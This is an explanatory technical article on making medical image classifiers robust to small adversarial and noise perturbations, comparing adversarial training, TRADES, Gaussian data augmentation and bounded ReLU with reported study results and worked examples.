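# Adversarial training, Gaussian data augmentation and bounded ReLU as defences for medical image classifiers

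## Small image changes that mislead medical classifiers

Adversarial training, Gaussian data augmentation and bounded ReLU are ways to make a neural network less sensitive to small changes in the images it classifies. In medicine, these images are CT, MRI and X-ray scans, photographs of the skin or retina, and microscope slides, and the network assigns each one a label such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Almost 30% of US hospitals had AI in imaging in 2023, according to *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026). A change too small for a radiologist to notice can make a network mislabel a scan it would otherwise label correctly, even if the network scores well on ordinary test images. An attacker can compute such a change, and scanners also introduce small changes as noise. Each defence changes either the network or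 its training images, and none needs a separate program to inspect incoming scans.

### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 1 for white. It processes these numbers in layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, restrict each neuron to a small patch of the layer below, often 3 by 3, and reuse the same weights at every position. A pattern such as an edge therefore produces the same response wherever it lies in the scan.

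The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. For example, two classes with logits 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the label is the class with the higher probability. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the whole classifier as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where x is the image and Z(x) the logits.

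Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.31 if that probability is 73%, and 1.31 if it is 27%. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same method gives the gradient with respect to the input image, which has one entry per pixel. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explains that attackers use such gradients to adjust the image instead of the weights.

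### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, yet the network classifies it wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that they could make every network they studied misclassify every image they tried, using changes that were hard to see. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the term formally. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, the altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attack may make.

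Three distances, or norms, are commonly used. Suppose an image has only three pixels, with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and an attacker changes them to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76).

- L0 counts the pixels that differ: 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.04.

The three norms give very different distances on a full-size scan. If every pixel of a 512-by-512 slice changes by 0.01, the L-infinity distance is 0.01, the L2 distance is 5.12 and the L0 distance is 262,144. A budget therefore means little without its norm and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner add that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

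In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks, including ReLU networks, behave linearly enough for many tiny pixel changes to add up to a large change in output. A linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the total grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 262,144 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.01, the total grows by about 26. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.05, which is 512 times less.

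### Four attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this argument. It changes an image x in one step to x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x). If the gradient is positive, negative and positive for the three pixels above, an ε of 0.02 changes (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.52, 0.18, 0.82).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient for each one, and moves the image back to the edge of the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points and reached similar losses each time. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open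 Foundation Models* (2025).

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the few pixels that most influence the output. Papernot and colleagues, who devised it, fooled a network that classifies handwritten digits 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels on average.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest image change that makes a network give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the network gives that label. In one extreme case, the attack misled a large photograph classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

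All four need gradients, which can't be computed without the network's weights. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has the weights and full knowledge of any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and works through a substitute network. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that misleads one network tends to mislead others trained for the same task. The attacker can train the substitute on similar data or, as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes, on synthetic images that the target network has labelled.

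Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested both settings on three undefended medical classifiers. They ran PGD for 20 steps with an L-infinity budget of 0.02 and could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye.

| Task | Accuracy, unaltered images | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
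| Collapsed lung, chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma, skin images | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The attacks in the black-box column were probably easier than that name suggests, because the stand-in network had the same architecture as the target. Under the definitions in *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021), this would count as a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's structure but not its weights. Finlayson and colleagues argue, in effect, that an attacker could realistically know the structure in medicine, where most successful systems adapt one of a few public architectures. Medical images are also highly standardised, so an attacker does not have to allow for the changes in light and angle that can spoil an attack on a road sign.

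### Deliberate alteration

The most commonly cited motive is fraud. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a network confirms the diagnosis, and a dermatologist who alters borderline images to obtain that confirmation. Expert reviewers would struggle to catch this, since experts disagree about borderline cases. A company running a drug trial could alter chest scans so that tumours seem to respond to treatment. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images so that a network classifies them as negative, to avoid paying for operations.

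These cases are hypothetical, and the papers present them that way. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) describes malicious attacks of this kind as "hardly found in real life", and suggests that this is why medical imaging has made little use of robustness research. It argues that robustness matters even without an attacker, because a wrong prediction can be dangerous and the abnormalities that matter may themselves be rare edge cases. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that many of the archives in which hospitals store and exchange scans lack modern security features, so it is plausible that an attacker could gain access. There is strong evidence that such attacks would work, but little that anyone carries them out on patients' scans.

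### Noise from the scanner

In 2019, Vatian, Gusarova and colleagues proposed in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on the Efficiency of Interpretation* that noise could turn an ordinary CT or MRI scan into a "natural" adversarial example, one that no attacker designed. How likely this is depends partly on what the noise looks like, which differs between machines.

A CT scanner counts X-ray photons, and the counts fluctuate by chance. *A review on chest CT scanning parameters implemented in COVID-19 patients* states that this quantum noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of tube current and exposure time, so cutting the current to a quarter doubles the noise. Low-dose CT exposes the patient to less radiation but produces noisier images. *Optimal Dose Levels in Screening Chest CT* lists proposals to lower the tube current that would reduce the dose by 50% to 84%. By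 the square-root rule, an 84% reduction would raise the noise to two and a half times its original level. Vatian and colleagues give a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means cleaner) of 30 to 40 decibels for ordinary CT and 20 to 30 or less for low-dose CT.

The photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events. *Improving Spatial Adaptivity of Nonlocal Means in Low-Dosed CT Imaging* reports that after a logarithm converts the counts into measurements of tissue, the noise is approximately Gaussian (normally distributed), with a spread that depends on the signal. The scanner's software then combines measurements from many angles into one picture. According to *Adaptively Tuned Iterative Low Dose CT Image Denoising*, the noise in that picture varies from place to place, is hard to model and often includes streaks. Adding independent Gaussian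 noise to each pixel is therefore a convenient simplification of CT noise.

An MRI scanner records complex numbers, and thermal noise adds a Gaussian error to the real and imaginary parts of each. The errors stay Gaussian when a mathematical transform turns the record into an image. However, doctors generally read the magnitude, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared parts. The magnitude can never be negative, and its noise follows the Rician distribution. *MRI at low field* explains that this distribution is close to Gaussian where the signal is strong, but lopsided where the signal is less than twice the noise. *Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning* gives the formula for the average reading, which is biased: it always exceeds the true signal, and by more as the signal weakens. With no signal, the average reading is about 1.25 times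 the standard deviation of the underlying noise. Patients add other disturbances by moving and breathing, and unevenness in the magnetic field distorts brightness, as *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes.

### Why one defence may not serve both purposes

Random noise does far less harm than a change of the same size computed to mislead the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The classifier still labelled 51% of the digits correctly, although they were hardly readable. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

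*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) made a fairer comparison on medical images by matching noisy and attacked versions for structural similarity to the original. On skin lesions, Inception-v4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 76.1% with Gaussian noise and to 63.3% under attack. The accuracy of MobileNet, a much smaller network, fell from 80.0% to 64.7% and 56.4% respectively. The attack figures are averages over three methods whose results varied widely, and under FGSM alone MobileNet classified only 21% to 34% of the images correctly. Attacks did more damage to both networks, but a loss of 15 points to barely visible noise is a serious fault in a diagnostic tool, even if nobody attacks it.

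Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use this difference to detect attacks. They add Gaussian noise with a sigma of a few hundredths to each incoming image and compare the network's outputs before and after. The scores barely change for clean images but tend to move back towards the original class for attacked ones. They explain that the noise overwhelms the faint computed pattern while leaving the picture mostly intact. Finlayson and colleagues had described adversarial examples as robust to random noise, so the effect probably depends on how large the noise is relative to the attack.

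A defence against scanner noise has to keep the label right for nearly all the random changes a scanner is likely to make, whereas a defence against an attacker has to do so for every change within the perturbation budget. If one random perturbation in 10,000 produces a wrong label, a radiology department would meet that error about once in 10,000 such scans. An attacker needs only one such perturbation and can use the gradient to search for it. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, so training on random noise may leave many of them in place.

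Protection against attacks does not guarantee protection against noise. Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.03 changes about three in four pixels by more than 0.01, so a network that withstands every change within an L-infinity budget of 0.01 can still misclassify a noisy image. CT streaks and the upward bias of MRI noise are a further difficulty because they have a structure that independent Gaussian noise lacks.

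### What the three defences alter

Adversarial training alters the training images by running an attack such as FGSM or PGD against the network as it learns, and trains the network to label the altered images correctly.

Gaussian data augmentation adds copies of the training images with normally distributed noise, so it does not depend on any attack strategy. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for such defences, describes this as an important advantage.

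Bounded ReLU changes the activation function, not the images. It passes positive sums unchanged up to a cut-off t and outputs t for any larger sum. Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed it as a defence, together with Gaussian augmentation, in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). According to *JumpReLU* (2019), they aimed to damp large signals so that small pixel changes would not build up from layer to layer.

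## Adversarial training: how it works and what it costs

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network, by altering each training image to raise the loss, and updating the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The correct label stays the same because a change within the perturbation budget should not alter what the scan shows.

### One training step

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) applied adversarial training to chest X-rays, knee MRI and lung CT in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. In their setup, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

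1. The program draws a batch of 64 images and their labels.
2. It holds the weights still, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, and moves every pixel by 0.0025 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 0.005 from its original value, the program moves it back to that limit. This is the budget ε, in the L-infinity norm.
4. It repeats the second and third operations until it has done them ten times.
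5. It computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

Two steps in the same direction take a pixel's value to the edge of the perturbation budget. The remaining eight let the value move back if the gradient changes sign. Training on each batch changes the network slightly, so the attack on the next batch starts again from unaltered images.

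Suppose a classifier multiplies an image's three pixels by the weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and adds the results to get a score, where a higher score means that a tumour is more likely. An image of a tumour has the pixels (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), so its score is 0.48 − 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.53. Because the loss rises as the score falls, an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 lowers the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The altered image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and its score is 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.37. If a softmax over the score and 0 gives the probability of a tumour, the step lowers the probability from 63% to 59% and raises the loss from 0.46 to 0.53.

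The attack lowered the score by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. The weights (0.8, 0, 0.1) also give this image a score of 0.53, but their sizes add up to only 0.9, so the same attack lowers the score to 0.44. The two sets of weights are equally good on this image under ordinary training, but adversarial training favours the second because its loss after the attack is lower.

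Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for a linear score like this one, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage. They also compare adversarial training with a simpler way to keep weights small, which is to add a multiple of the weights' total size to the loss. This penalty keeps shrinking the weights even after the network classifies the altered images confidently, while the effect of adversarial training weakens. On handwritten digits, they trained successfully on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with an error above 5% on the training images.

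### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues express the goal of adversarial training in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, E is the average over all images x and their labels y, and δ is again the change to the image. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change with the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for weights that make this highest loss small on average.

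If the inner maximum is small enough for a scan, no change within the budget can mislead the network on that scan. PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Adversarial training therefore gives strong evidence of robustness within the budget but does not guarantee it.

The outer problem is also difficult because a different δ may become the worst one once the weights change, so it's not obvious that an update computed for the old δ helps. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst δ does give a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

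### Keeping unaltered images in the loss

The min-max objective trains only on altered images. Many versions of the method add the original images back, to protect clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted average:

α × L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) × L(θ, x + δ, y)

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the loss on the adversarial example. They set α to 0.5, their initial guess, and didn't try other values because it worked well enough. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, describe a similar loss that leaves the first term unweighted and multiplies the second by an adjustable number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RobMedNAS*, trained networks to produce synthetic CT images from MRI scans. They altered each image by FGSM with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise left it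 unaltered, which gives the same mixture on average.

TRADES takes a different approach to the second term. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may get the original wrong already, or it may get the original right but have a decision boundary so close that a change within ε crosses it. The total error under attack is the sum of these two errors, and TRADES gives each its own term:

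L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for image x. The first term compares the prediction for the unaltered image with the correct label. The second compares the predictions before and after the attack, and so penalises any change within the budget that shifts the output. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. A common choice for the second comparison is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues used this form with β = 5 in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026).

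Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 73% for an unaltered scan and 60% for the altered one. The min-max objective uses only the altered scan, for a loss of 0.51. The mixed loss with α = 0.5 averages this with the unaltered scan's loss of 0.31, which gives 0.41. For TRADES, the first term is 0.31 and the divergence is 0.037, so the total with β = 5 is 0.50.

The second term of TRADES contains no label, so it can be computed for unlabelled scans. This could be useful in medicine, where labels are expensive. Without a label, however, the term rewards a stable prediction even if it is wrong, and only the first term corrects the mistake. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, which gives the attack no direction to follow. TRADES therefore adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step.

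Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase, from 0.1 to 1, raised accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. The second raised accuracy under attack by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, probably because digits are easier to tell apart. The amount of clean accuracy lost in exchange for robustness evidently depends on the task, so figures from photographs may not apply to scans.

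### Precomputed and freshly computed examples

The term "adversarial training" also covers a simpler procedure: computing a set of adversarial examples once, adding them to the training data and retraining the network. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They steered an image generator to produce altered X-rays meant to mislead a trained classifier, then retrained the classifier on the original X-rays and the altered ones, correctly labelled.

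A fixed set of adversarial examples takes much less computation, but those examples exploit the errors of the old network. Retraining changes the weights, and the new network has its own weak points, which a white-box attack can find. Goodfellow and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the examples throughout training, so that they always target the current network.

Adversarial examples computed against one network can reveal little about another, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show. Their PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. It scored 86.0% on adversarial examples computed against an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, but only 45.8% on examples computed against its own weights. It would have seemed almost immune if tested only on the first kind. It would also have had little left to learn from those examples, because it already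 classified most of them correctly. Mądry and colleagues consider training on adversarial examples from other, similar networks ineffective against white-box attacks, because PGD can still reliably find errors in the resulting network.

### One step or many

When the score is linear, as in the three-pixel example, FGSM's single step and PGD's smaller steps produce the same image. The two attacks differ when the loss is nonlinear within the budget. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel brightens by up to 0.03 and falls after that. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM overshoots the peak, whereas PGD with steps of 0.01 stays close to it.

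Such curves do occur in medical classifiers. Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended network that grades diabetic eye disease into four classes, with a clean accuracy of 50.0%. FGSM reduced this to 9.2% with a budget of 4/255, but only to 20.4% with a budget of 8/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the best attack cannot become weaker as the budget grows. FGSM did worse at 8/255 because it overshot. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.4% and 0% at the same two budgets.

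A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to other changes, because these one-step examples are a narrow, predictable set. This failure is known as label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, FGSM-trained networks did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD.

In an early study, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM training to reduce a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but did not test it with a multi-step attack. The trained network's error was slightly higher, at 19.6%, on adversarial examples computed against the original network. An attack that uses a network's own weights should cause at least as many errors as one that doesn't, so FGSM probably missed some of the remaining errors.

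FGSM training is more reasonable with small budgets. Mądry and colleagues explain that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples. Medical budgets tend to be small, but the two attacks can still differ. On Dong and colleagues' two-class version of the retinal task, the undefended network scored 47.1% under FGSM and 21.3% under PGD with a budget of just 1/255. The PGD-trained network scored 57.5% under both attacks with that budget, and 45.4% under FGSM and 43.3% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. PGD training thus seems to make the loss closer to linear within the budget.

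PGD training can also fail in a more obvious way, by producing a network that gives every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues found that this sometimes happened with small networks, although the same networks classified well after ordinary training. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

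### Choosing a budget for medical images

The budget has to be large enough to cover the changes that matter and small enough to keep the label correct. Goodfellow and colleagues base a lower limit on the precision of the image file. A file with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.004, so a classifier should not respond to them. Han and colleagues' budget of 0.005 is just above this limit. Many scanners record 12 bits per pixel, and by the same argument the limit for their raw images would be 16 times lower.

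The upper limit on ε, the attack's L-infinity budget, depends on how faint the abnormality is. An attack can darken a bright spot by ε and brighten its surroundings by ε, which removes any contrast up to 2ε. With ε = 8/255, it can remove contrast of about 6% of the brightness range. If a CT image covers 400 Hounsfield units (the scale of X-ray density) from black to white, such an attack could erase a lesion that differs from the surrounding tissue by 25 units. Training would then teach the network to report a lesion that is no longer visible. Mądry and colleagues note that a budget above half the brightness range allows an attacker to turn any image uniformly grey.

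Researchers have chosen budgets in several ways. Mouton and colleagues used 4/255, a common value for photographs, and Dong and colleagues used up to 8/255. For two lung tasks, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with increasing budgets and noted where its accuracy began to fall, which gave them a budget of 2 for X-rays and 0.3 for ultrasound. For mammograms they used 0.15, following an earlier study that had done well with a small value. These last three budgets look like L2 distances. If so, and if pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 spread evenly over a 225-by-225 X-ray changes each pixel by about 0.009.

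The networks in *RobMedNAS* received MRI scans rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so its budget of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation of the scan's brightness, not a fifth of the range from black to white. The 40-fold difference between 0.2 and Han and colleagues' 0.005 therefore doesn't measure how much larger the budget is.

### Computing time and network size

An ordinary update needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each attack step adds one more of each, so an update in PGD training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as long as an ordinary one. That is about twice as long for FGSM, 8 times as long for the 7 steps that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used, and 11 times as long for 10 steps. Zhang and colleagues state in the TRADES paper that adversarial training is typically more than 10 times slower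 than ordinary training, but they also cite faster algorithms that remove nearly all of the extra time.

Including the unaltered images in the loss function adds one more pass. With ten attack steps and both kinds of image in the loss, Han and colleagues' network needed about 12 forward and backward passes per X-ray, or about 2.3 million each time through a training set of 191,027 X-rays. Dong and colleagues timed only the attacks on their retinal photographs, which took 0.6 seconds with FGSM and 22.6 seconds with PGD. According to *RobMedNAS*, adversarial training also takes more updates to converge, so total computation increases by a larger factor than computation per update.

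Adversarial training can also require a larger network, which takes more computation. Goodfellow and colleagues increased theirs from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. The same seems to hold for medical images. After PGD training on four grades of diabetic eye disease, a large network in Dong and colleagues' tests scored 45.7% under PGD with a budget of 8/255, and a small one designed for mobile devices scored 28.3%.

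These drawbacks mostly affect training. After training, the network classifies a scan as fast as any other network of the same size, because it no longer computes attacks. A hospital that buys a finished classifier would face the extra computation only if it had to retrain the network, for example for a new scanner.

### Clean accuracy: the case for a negligible loss

A loss of clean accuracy would affect every patient, whether or not anyone attacked their images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Han and colleagues set out to show that medical classifiers can avoid most of this loss.

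They used three public collections: CheXpert, with 191,027 frontal chest X-rays for training; 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans; and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. On each, they compared three versions of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, using ordinary training, PGD training, or PGD training with dual batch normalisation. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

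Batch normalisation is a standard operation between layers. It subtracts the average of each signal over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then rescales the result with two learned numbers. Adversarial examples produce signals with different averages and spreads from those of unaltered images. If both kinds share one set of normalisation values, the values fit neither very well. Dual batch normalisation keeps two sets and shares all the other weights:

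L(θ′, γ; x, y) + max over δ of L(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here γ is the set for unaltered images, γ′ the set for adversarial examples, and θ′ the shared weights.

With a single set of batch normalisation layers, PGD training significantly lowered the AUC on the knee and lung scans compared with ordinary training. The difference was smaller on the much larger X-ray dataset. With two sets, Han and colleagues found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three datasets. They concluded that the loss of accuracy "appears almost negligible" given enough data and dual batch normalisation.

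To test the effect of the amount of training data, they repeated the X-ray experiment with 1% and 10% of the training images. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung, the version with a single set did about as well with 10% of the images as with all of them, while the version with two sets kept improving as images were added. Pneumonia was an exception, as both adversarially trained versions were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary network, possibly because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed it.

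The CheXpert results give only limited support for "almost negligible". The test set had just 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, so they could easily have missed a real loss of a few points. They also tested the networks on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, a large enough sample to make small differences easier to detect. The version with two sets came close to the ordinary network overall on these X-rays but was slightly worse for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

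A second problem is that a hospital would have to choose one normalisation set for all scans, because nobody knows in advance whether a scan has been attacked. The high AUC comes from running unaltered images through the set reserved for them, and Han and colleagues attribute the robustness to the other set. The AUC results do not show that either set alone provides both full clean accuracy and full robustness.

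### What radiologists made of the saliency maps

Han and colleagues report a benefit that has nothing to do with attacks. A saliency map colours each pixel by the gradient of the loss, to show which parts of a scan most affect the network's output. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images from each collection, on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points to it clearly and unambiguously). The average ratings were:

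| Images | Ordinary training | PGD training | PGD training, dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The three-pixel example helps to explain the improvement. In that example, the damage from an attack was ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. In a deep network, the damage is approximately ε times the sum of the pixel gradients' sizes. Training that reduces this sum leaves large gradients only where they help the classification most, so the map loses much of its speckle.

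Training with Gaussian noise did not have the same effect. One radiologist rated the resulting X-ray maps 1.14 at a sigma of 0.01 and 1.35 at a sigma of 0.1, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarially trained networks. Even the highest average rating in the main study, 2.69, was between "doubtful" and "definite partial" correlation on the rating scale. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps would improve diagnosis.

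### Larger losses in later studies

Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracy for the same small network after ordinary training, PGD training and TRADES:

| Task | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, 2 classes | 71.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| Retinal photographs, 4 classes | 50.0% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| Skin images, 2 classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 62.3% |
| Skin images, 3 classes | 60.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

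The drop they call slight ranges from 2.6 to 12.5 points, and a loss at the upper end would matter in a screening programme. Mouton and colleagues report losses of 2 to 12 points on five other sets of medical images. In Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' study, adversarial training preserved clean accuracy on chest X-rays but reduced it on lung ultrasound. In *RobMedNAS*, adversarial training slightly reduced the overlap between synthetic and real bone on unaltered scans, from 0.786 to 0.775 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised it from 0.539 to 0.742 under an FGSM attack.

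These results do not directly contradict Han and colleagues, whose knee and lung networks lost accuracy without dual batch normalisation. Dong and colleagues trained on only 960 retinal photographs and used a budget of 8/255, about six times Han and colleagues' 0.005. A larger budget forces the network to ignore more of the faint detail in an image, some of which may help with diagnosis.

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, however. Dong and colleagues also trained networks with ordinary batch normalisation on 8,000 chest X-rays, about 4% of the number in CheXpert, and adversarial training did not lower the AUC on unaltered X-rays. It was 0.710 after ordinary training, 0.714 after PGD training with a budget of 8/255, and 0.736 with a budget of 4/255. They suggest that chest X-rays are so similar that small perturbations add useful variety to the training data. The network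 trained with the smaller budget was less robust to an attack of 8/255, with an AUC of 0.304 compared with 0.355 for the network trained with the larger budget, though both were worse than chance.

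## Gaussian data augmentation: training on random noise

Gaussian data augmentation replaces the attack in adversarial training with random noise. The training program adds a random number to every pixel of an image, keeps the correct label and trains the network on the result. The numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of sigma (σ), so most are small and they are as often negative as positive.

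### An average instead of a maximum

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi and colleagues express the goal as:

min over θ of E [ average over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ from N(0, σ²)

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within a perturbation budget, while Gaussian data augmentation minimises the average loss over random noise of any size. Very large changes are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

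No program can average over every possible δ, so it draws N samples for each image and averages the loss over those:

min over θ of E [ (1/N) × (L(θ, x + δ₁, y) + ... + L(θ, x + δ_N, y)) ]

The approximation's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so it approaches zero as N grows. Zantedeschi and colleagues used ten noisy copies per image, which gives about a third of the error of one copy.

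The three-pixel classifier with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) shows how weak this training signal is. Noise with a sigma of 0.1 leaves the average score at 0.53 and gives it a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(0.8² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.099. Low scores add slightly more to the loss than high scores take away, so the average loss rises from 0.463 to 0.464, compared with 0.525 after the FGSM step with ε = 0.1. Both kinds of training favour the alternative weights (0.8, 0, 0.1), which make the score less sensitive. These weights lower the loss by 0.028 under the attack but by only 0.0004 under noise, about 70 times less.

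### The two claimed effects

Zantedeschi and colleagues gave two reasons to expect Gaussian augmentation to protect against attacks. First, training on noisy copies strengthens the network in many directions around each image, whereas adversarial training usually strengthens it in only one. Any random noise would have this effect. Second, they argued that Gaussian noise, unlike other random noise, teaches the network to lower its confidence gradually as an image moves away from a training example, instead of staying confident in regions where it has seen no data.

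They illustrated both effects with two datasets of points on a plane. In one, the first class formed a circle inside the second, and in the other, the classes formed two half-moons. They added one artificial point for each original, using FGSM, two other attacks, uniform noise or Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.3. For each method, they trained a small network on the original and artificial points together. Confidence changed most smoothly with Gaussian noise, and accuracy on the original points did not fall.

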